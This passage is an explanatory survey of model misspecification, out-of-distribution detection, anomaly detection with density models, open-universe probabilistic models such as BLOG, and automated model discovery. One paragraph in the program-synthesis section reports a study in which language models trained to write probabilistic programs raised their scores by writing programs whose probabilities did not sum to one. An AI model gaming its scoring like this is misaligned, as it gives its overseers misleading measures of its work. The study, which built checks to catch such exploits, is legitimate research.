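Huggins et al. (2020), in *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and average the posteriors. If the original has 5,050 heads, about 84 per cent of the new datasets have more heads than tails, so 0.6 gets an average probability of about 0.84. Averaging would reduce the share of datasets in which one of the two false hypotheses gets a probability above 0.99 from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent. The method assumes that we can resample the observations as independent draws, and it still divides all the probability between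 the two false hypotheses, 0.4 and 0.6.

We can find out whether both hypotheses are wrong by comparing the data with what each one predicts. The count of 5,050 heads is 19 standard deviations below the number expected under 0.6, and even further above the number expected under 0.4. In *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, a check of this kind revealed a wrong assumption about the shape of the evolutionary tree of horseflies. The parameter estimates had passed a calibration test, which uses data simulated from the model itself. A predictive check can also miss an error if it doesn't compare the feature of the data that the model gets wrong. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* instead weights each model by how close it comes to a flexible reference model, which helps only if the reference model is close to the truth.

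### Networks far from their training data

For a very common type of neural network, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 100 per cent as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The proof has three steps:

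1. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the raw score for every class is a linear function of the input.
2. Start from any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. The input moves outwards in a straight line, which can't re-enter a region after leaving it, because the regions are convex. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one forever.
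3. In that last region, each score is a constant plus a slope times α. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose the scores for two classes in the last region are 0.3α + 1 and 0.2α + 4. They are equal at α = 30. At α = 100, the first class leads by 7 and has a probability of 0.999. At α = 200, it leads by 17, and its probability is 0.99999996. Dividing all the scores by a constant before softmax, a common fix for overconfidence, only moves the same probability to a more distant input.

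The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in the last region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network. It also assumes that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. In their tests, multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to make a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs 99.9 per cent confident, but most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images.

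The problem also depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to the scores, and its contribution fades with distance. Far from all the examples, the scores become equal, and so do the class probabilities. Hein and colleagues say that getting the same guarantee for ordinary neural networks is a very important open problem.

### When unfamiliar images are more probable

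A generative model estimates the density p(x) of the input itself, so it should be able to flag an input that fits none of the classes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea by training a model on CIFAR-10 and then showing it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The results below are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

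| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| A single flat colour | 0.589 |

An image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits per number between the two test sets adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model thus gives a typical house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher than that of a typical picture of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model gave the same ranking, and averaging five separately trained models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density.

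Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to pixel variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the values in SVHN vary less, so its images lie nearer the centre of the distribution. Making images greyer raised the density the model assigned them, which supports this explanation. Their mathematical argument covers only a restricted version of the model and uses what they call a crude approximation.

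A related explanation is that in many dimensions, the region of highest density contains almost none of the data. If 100 features each follow a standard normal distribution, the density at the centre is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher than at a typical point, yet almost no data fall near the centre. This suggests rejecting inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. Such a test would catch most of the house numbers, but an unknown image with an ordinary density would pass. Other researchers blame the gap between the learned density and the true one.

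Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the true density would not settle which inputs are anomalous. Density depends on how we record the data, even when the records contain the same information, because spreading points out lowers it. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides evenly distributed between 0 and 10 centimetres. If we record the side, every tile has the same density. If we record the area, a 9-centimetre tile has one ninth of the density of a 1-centimetre tile, so a rule that flags the lowest densities picks out the largest tiles. If we record the square root of the side, the same rule picks out the smallest.

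Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, we can re-code data from any distribution so that every point has the same density. Neither a density threshold nor the test for unusually high and low densities can then separate anomalies from other points. We can also re-code the data to rank the points by density in any order we like. Their argument assumes that, with unlimited data, the way we record an object should not affect whether it counts as an anomaly. Treating pixels as the right way to record a picture is an additional assumption about anomalies, and Le Lan and Dinh want users to state such assumptions openly.

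The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because re-coding changes both by the same factor. We could therefore compare the density of known inputs with a density for unknown ones. But we would have to choose the second density, as with the explicit "other" class, where a wider range made the classifier less likely to reject the same input.

### What known data cannot reveal

Could a better method learn to detect every kind of unknown input? Learning theory makes this question precise with three premises:

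1. The method trains only on inputs from known classes.
2. In use, the unknown inputs can have any distribution.
3. With enough training data, the method's error rate must approach the lowest possible for that particular mix of known and unknown inputs.

No method can satisfy the third premise in every case that the first two allow. Suppose the known inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 10, and half of all inputs in use are unknown. If the unknown inputs all lie between 9 and 10, the best rule rejects everything in that interval. This rejects every unknown input and a tenth of the known ones, for a total error of 5 per cent. If the unknown inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the best rule rejects that interval instead. The training data are the same in both cases, so the method must choose the same rule. Rejecting only the wrong interval gives an error of 55 per cent, and rejecting both intervals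 gives 10 per cent. More training data would not help, because it would still not include any unknown inputs.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a condition that any learnable problem must meet and use it to prove several impossibility theorems. They add that some practical problems may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions. For instance, if we know that the known inputs fill a single interval and that unknown ones never fall inside it, a method can accept everything between the smallest and largest training examples. With 1,000 examples, it would accept no unknown inputs and reject only about 0.2 per cent of known ones.

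The results also depend on what "enough training data" means. Suppose the known inputs leave a gap somewhere between 0 and 10, and the unknown inputs fall in that gap. A method can find a gap of any given width if it has enough examples, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every width. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that works in all cases, while non-uniform learnability allows the size to depend on the case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they supply algorithms for the learnable cases. However, a user who does not know the width of the gap still does not know whether the data are sufficient.

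### Are the methods answering the wrong question?

Yucen Li and colleagues criticise detection methods more directly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), arguing that neither a classifier's confidence nor unusual features reliably show whether a picture belongs to a known class. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane that happens to have some of those features, even though the aeroplane looks like neither animal. Low confidence may only mean that a picture could be either a cat or a dog, and unusual features may belong to an unusual dog. They argue that larger networks, combined scores and training on sample outliers do not solve this problem.

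These scores can still help detect unknown classes, even though they measure something else. In several benchmarks, networks' accuracy on the known classes correlated strongly with their detection of unknown ones, although they had been trained only to classify. But the mismatch does explain why a good result on one set of unknowns may not carry over to another.

Another approach, taken by Chen and colleagues, is to check the evidence for the particular class that the classifier predicts. They target confident errors, which an average over all unknown inputs can obscure. In their test on birds, a maximum softmax threshold accepted 16 per cent of all unknown birds, but 44 per cent of those that the classifier labelled with at least 0.9 confidence. Their method reduces such errors, but it still relies on distances between features that the network learned without seeing the unknown classes.

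### A rejection rule is also a model

Every rule for rejecting inputs contains an assumption about what unknown inputs are like, so the rule can be misspecified too. Hein and colleagues' attempt to repair their networks is a clear example. They trained one version of the CIFAR-10 network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images. Another version did the same on noise that a program had altered to make the network as confident as possible. The table gives the average probability of the top class, for which 0.1 is the minimum:

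| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise solved the problem for noise and helped considerably with house numbers. It made almost no difference for CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs from other categories, because noise does not resemble a photograph of an unfamiliar animal. Both versions classified the original photographs about as accurately as before, so a test on known data would not have revealed the difference.

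More recent methods also depend on their assumptions. Zhao and colleagues show that their test, which adds noise to the network's parameters, separates known from unknown inputs well when the classes have distinct features, but less well when the features overlap. They report better results than five existing methods on most measures across three datasets. Their method also has a second stage that learns from inputs collected in use, which relaxes the assumption that a method is trained only on known classes. But this stage relies on the first stage's predictions of which inputs are unknown, so most of these predictions have to be right.

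Chen and colleagues (2026) show that an assumption that works well on one dataset can work badly on another. They set each method to reject the same share of known inputs as their own method did, then measured how many of the confident unknowns it accepted. A check for features outside the main patterns in the training data accepted 34 per cent of these unknowns on birds but 7 per cent on aircraft. Requiring an input to pass both this check and the checks on the predicted class lowered the figure for birds to 19 per cent but raised the figure for aircraft to the same level.

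Choosing the balance between the checks from known data alone did not give the best result either. For aircraft, the balance that worked best on known data would have accepted 11 per cent of the confident unknowns. The fixed step towards the general check reduced this to 7 per cent.

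## Unknown instances and unknown kinds

A rejection rule can flag an input that fits nothing on the list, but it can't identify the input. An open-universe model can go further and add an object to explain what it observes. The new object is an unknown instance, one more object of a kind that the model already describes. An unknown kind is something that the model has no terms for. The argument that open-universe models cannot handle unknown kinds runs as follows:

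1. A model assigns probability only to worlds that its vocabulary can describe.
2. Its number statements add objects only of the types declared in it.
3. An object of an undeclared kind therefore has probability zero.
4. If such an object exists anyway, the model will attribute its effects to the declared types or to noise.

The first premise is true by definition, and the second follows from the syntax of BLOG, where every number statement names a declared type. Even a very permissive prior adds only instances of those types. For example, NET-VISA's uniform location prior allows an event anywhere on Earth, but every event is a single point in space and time.

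The last step also assumes that the declared types or noise could have produced the effects. If they could not, the program returns no answer, so the user at least knows that something is wrong. A wrong answer is harder to notice. Russell's model of burglaries and earthquakes, for example, does not include gas leaks. If a leak sets off the alarm in one house, his numbers give a probability of 76 per cent for a false alarm, 18 per cent for a burglary and 6 per cent for an earthquake. If it sets off the alarms in all three houses of a region, three separate false alarms become very unlikely, and the probability of an earthquake rises to 99 per cent.

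### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted noticeably from its predicted path. Some astronomers suspected that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was correct and calculated where an unseen planet must be to cause the drift. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night he looked.

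Neptune was an unknown instance. Astronomers already had the type "planet" and a law for how planets pull on each other, so they only had to add one more object with a mass and an orbit. They could not have inferred Neptune without that law. The standard radar-tracking model could not make a similar inference, because it treats aircraft as moving independently. *Unifying Logic and Probability* notes that the modeller would first have to let one object's path depend on another's.

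Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun slowly moves around the Sun, and in 1859 he reported that it moved 38 arcseconds (38/3,600 of a degree) per century faster than the known planets could explain. He proposed that one or more unseen bodies circled inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon claimed to have seen one, and it became known as Vulcan.

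We can use made-up priors to calculate what a model with Newton's law built in would infer. Suppose the prior odds of a planet inside Mercury's orbit are 1 to 1,000, and one such planet in 100 would have the right mass and orbit to produce the excess. If the excess of 38 arcseconds is 7.6 standard errors, the data are about 3.5 × 10¹² times more likely given a planet with the right mass and orbit than given measurement error alone. The posterior odds in favour of Vulcan are then about 35 million to one.

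Failed searches lower these odds. If each search had a 90 per cent chance of finding Vulcan, ten failures would divide the odds by ten billion. But the excess would still need an explanation, so the model would shift probability to bodies too small to see, if it allowed them, or to an unlikely measurement error. When nobody could confirm a planet, some astronomers similarly proposed a belt of small bodies, and later a cloud of dust.

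In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the excess. For an orbit of average radius a and eccentricity e around a mass M, the extra advance per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / [c² × a × (1 − e²)]

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, which matches the later, more accurate measurements. Nobody had to adjust the formula to fit Mercury. In general relativity, mass curves space and time, which no list of planets, masses and orbits can express, however long it is.

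The anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury looked alike at first. A Newtonian model with an unknown number of planets would have assigned a high probability to an unseen planet in both cases, correctly for Uranus and wrongly for Mercury. The argument is therefore sound for a model with a fixed vocabulary, but astronomers could replace their model. Most objections to the argument are attempts to let a program replace its model too.

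### Letting the model infer types

Milch and Russell give the example of a program that reads citations. It might find the same phrases after many titles and hypothesise a new type of object, which we would call conferences. It might also hypothesise a relation between researchers, "colleagues", to explain why certain names often appear together.

Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2006), in *Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model*, treat types as random. A Chinese restaurant process divides the objects into kinds, with no limit on how many there are. For each pair of kinds, the model draws a probability η from a base distribution, and a relation R then holds between objects i and j with probability

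P(R(i, j)) = η(kind of i, kind of j)

Suppose we have the phone records of six people. Three of them have each called all of the other three, and nobody has made any other calls. There are 30 ordered pairs of people, nine with a call and 21 without. If each η has a uniform prior, a block of pairs with h calls and t non-calls has probability h! × t! / (h + t + 1)!. Here are the probabilities of the records with one kind of person and with two:

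| | Blocks of pairs | Probability of the records |
|---|---|---|
| One kind | 9 calls and 21 non-calls | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two kinds | 9 calls; 9 non-calls; 6 non-calls; 6 non-calls | 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The records are about 90,000 times more probable with two kinds than with one. With a concentration parameter of 1, the prior probability of a single kind is 30 times that of this particular division, so the posterior odds are about 3,000 to one for two kinds. We might call the kinds salespeople and customers, although nobody declared either type. Kemp and colleagues applied the model to kinship systems and political data, among other things.

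This partly answers the second premise, but the relations are still given in advance, and a kind can only set their probabilities. For example, no division of people into kinds could express a rule that people call each other only in the evening. Milch and Russell made the same point about earlier programs that turned clusters into types. They wanted a program that could discover which roles needed filling, whereas in those programs each new type had a predetermined role.

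### Inventing predicates

A predicate is a property or relation, such as "smokes" or "is a colleague of". Kok and Domingos (2007), in *Statistical Predicate Invention*, aimed to discover new concepts, properties and relations in data. They used a second-order version of Markov logic, in which a rule can apply to relations as well as to people. For example, a single rule might be that any relation in a certain group that holds from x to y probably also holds from y to x.

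Kok and Domingos's method repeatedly regroups objects and relations, using the current groups of each to improve the groups of the other. It also allows several groupings at once, so the same people could be grouped by employer to predict who emails whom and by sports club to predict who meets on Saturdays. The infinite relational model puts each person in only one kind, and Kok and Domingos report that their method outperformed it on several datasets. The invented predicates are clusters of symbols already in the data, so the method would not produce a predicate for curved space from a table of planets and positions.

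Researchers disagreed about how far this work had progressed. In their letter to Communications of the ACM defending Markov logic, Domingos and three others also rejected Russell's claim that little was known about feasible ways to learn new vocabulary. They said their field had developed a wide variety of feasible algorithms for learning a model's structure. Russell replied that this would be excellent news, since the problem includes general program synthesis and the halting problem.

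His answer concerns the most general version of the problem, and an algorithm can be useful without solving that. But many structure-learning algorithms only find dependencies between predicates that somebody has supplied. *Structured Machine Learning*, an essay on open problems, recommends work on predicate invention and describes every word in the dictionary as essentially an invented predicate. It also says that progress had been limited and that most researchers seemed to consider the problem too hard.

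### Searching for whole models

Bayesian program synthesis is more ambitious. It treats each candidate model as a program and applies Bayes' rule to the programs themselves:

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program)

The prior usually comes from a grammar that builds programs one choice at a time. If a program takes 40 choices between two equally likely options, its prior is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. In a sufficiently general programming language, every model that a computer can run has a positive prior, so the third premise fails for any kind that a program can describe.

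Data that favour the 40-choice program by a trillion to one can make up for its low prior, but somebody must first find it among about a trillion programs of the same length, and in practice that search is the difficulty. Researchers have therefore restricted the search. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) mentions two classic ways to do this, grammars and predefined libraries of candidate terms.

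The grammar determines what the search can find. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2, which gives Mercury's orbit the right advance. More precise work on the Moon's orbit later ruled this out. A search with a grammar that allowed any power of distance could have found Hall's formula, but it could not have found general relativity.

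Newer systems use a language model to propose the programs. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes inference over a set of scientific simulators that the system generates as it goes. Box's LOOP, a baseline in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), automates the predictive checks that a statistician might do by hand. Its first language model writes a program, software fits the program to the data, and a second language model looks for misfits and suggests changes. *RefineStat* (2025) uses one small language model, which rewrites the prior or the likelihood when a program fails standard reliability checks. Its results are comparable to those of an earlier system that used two copies of GPT-4.

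Automating the search for models can produce programs that exploit the scoring method. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained language models to write programs that give the data a high probability. Within the first few training steps, the language models were raising their scores by writing programs whose probabilities did not sum to one. For example, a program that gives heads and tails a probability of 0.9 each would score 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, on any ten tosses, while a correct model of a fair coin would score about 0.001. Karwowski and colleagues prevent this with a restricted programming language, and their checks rejected every type of exploit that the language models had produced.

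### Models written on demand

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new probabilistic program for each situation. The language model first translates the observations and questions into code, leaving some functions undefined. It then describes relevant background knowledge and how the variables depend on each other, and finally writes a WebPPL program that defines everything. Ordinary Bayesian inference on the program gives the answers.

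They tested it on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the third experiment, 20 people added details of their own, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle, and another 20 people judged the athletes. One of the synthesised programs multiplied an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink. If the athlete then beats an opponent who pulls with a force of 120, this program infers that the athlete's strength is above about 92. A program without a variable for the drink would attribute the drink's effect to the athlete and infer a strength above 120.

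The programs matched people's judgments better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in words, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. Wong and colleagues measured agreement with people, so the results don't show how often the programs were right. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and expected stronger reasoning models to be better at both answering directly and writing the programs.

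Their system recombined familiar parts well but had difficulty creating new ones. It could not handle a remark like "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until they gave it an example of how to represent the order of events. WebPPL could already express that order, so the limit came from the language model's training and prompt. A current language model would probably solve the Mercury problem, but its training data includes Einstein's solution, so a better test would be a problem whose solution is not in that data.

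### From rejecting to naming

Image classifiers face a simpler version of the problem, in which the unknown kind is a missing class. In 2015, Bendale and Boult, who developed OpenMax to reject unknown images, described a process they called open-world recognition. After the system rejects unfamiliar inputs, people decide which classes they belong to and label them, and the classifier adds the new classes.

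In generalised category discovery, which Vaze and other researchers introduced in 2022, a program gets labelled pictures from some classes and unlabelled pictures from both those classes and new ones. It has to group all the unlabelled pictures by class itself. The new groups have no names, so the usual test matches the program's groups to the true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

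Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, found a flaw in this scoring. Recent programs learn the old classes from labelled examples, so those groups already have fixed meanings, but the matching can still rename them. In one illustration, only 12 pictures from an old class and a new one are in the right group. If the test swaps the two groups' labels, it counts 90 as correct. Their stricter test keeps the old labels fixed and matches only the new groups. These are the results for GET, one of the strongest programs they tested, as percentages of pictures classified correctly:

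| Pictures | Old classes, stricter test | New classes, usual test | New classes, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 95.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Birds | 76.9 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Cars | 92.3 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Aircraft | 67.7 | 58.2 | 55.7 |
| Herbarium plants | 78.5 | 41.1 | 17.1 |

Discovery works very well on broad categories but badly on the herbarium's 683 plant species. All seven programs tested scored 36 to 41 per cent on new species under the usual test but only 13 to 19 per cent under the stricter one, where GET fell from first place to fourth.

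Results have still clearly improved. *SEAL* (2025) reports that the original 2022 method scored 48.7 per cent on new birds and 29.9 per cent on new cars under the usual test. Scores also depend on the choice of pretrained network. When Wang and colleagues ran another program, SimGCD, it scored 44.6 per cent on new cars with the DINO network and 64.1 per cent with CLIP.

These tests usually give the program the number of classes, which a BLOG program would have to infer. The new classes are also groups in a feature space that the network already has. A botanist may consider a newly discovered group of plants a new species, and so a new kind, but in the program it is one more instance of the type "class", described by the same features as all the others. If two species differ only in their number of chromosomes, the program cannot tell them apart from photographs and will put them in one group.

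### Is the distinction sharp?

On one view, whether something is a new instance or a new kind depends only on how someone writes the model. A BLOG program could declare a type called *Kind*, include a number statement for it, and assign a kind to every other object. Discovering a new kind would then mean adding one more object, much as in the infinite relational model. Physicists can similarly describe Mercury's orbit in Newton's terms, because general relativity's effect on it is almost the same as that of a small extra force that weakens with the fourth power of distance.

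Dark matter fits this view well. Galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter can explain, and most astronomers attribute the difference to unseen matter. In calculating orbits, dark matter can be treated as more mass, as Neptune was, but a physicist listing the types of particle would probably have to add a new kind.

The opposing view is that any given model draws a sharp line between unknown instances and unknown kinds, and that rewriting the model only moves the line. A program with a type called *Kind* must still specify what a kind can do, and anything that does something else still has probability zero. Translations can also lose content. The extra force reproduces Mercury's orbit but, unlike general relativity, does not imply that clocks run slower near a large mass, so the two descriptions differ in more than wording.

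These views are compatible, since the first compares different vocabularies and the second holds one fixed. The second matters more to someone relying on a particular model, because the model's probabilities come from its current vocabulary. The second view also explains why a new instance is so much easier to add than a new kind. Adding Neptune to a Newtonian model took seven numbers, one for its mass and six for its orbit, and the existing law then predicted its position in the sky. Explaining Mercury's orbit without the hypothetical planet Vulcan took a new law, which changed the predictions for every planet.
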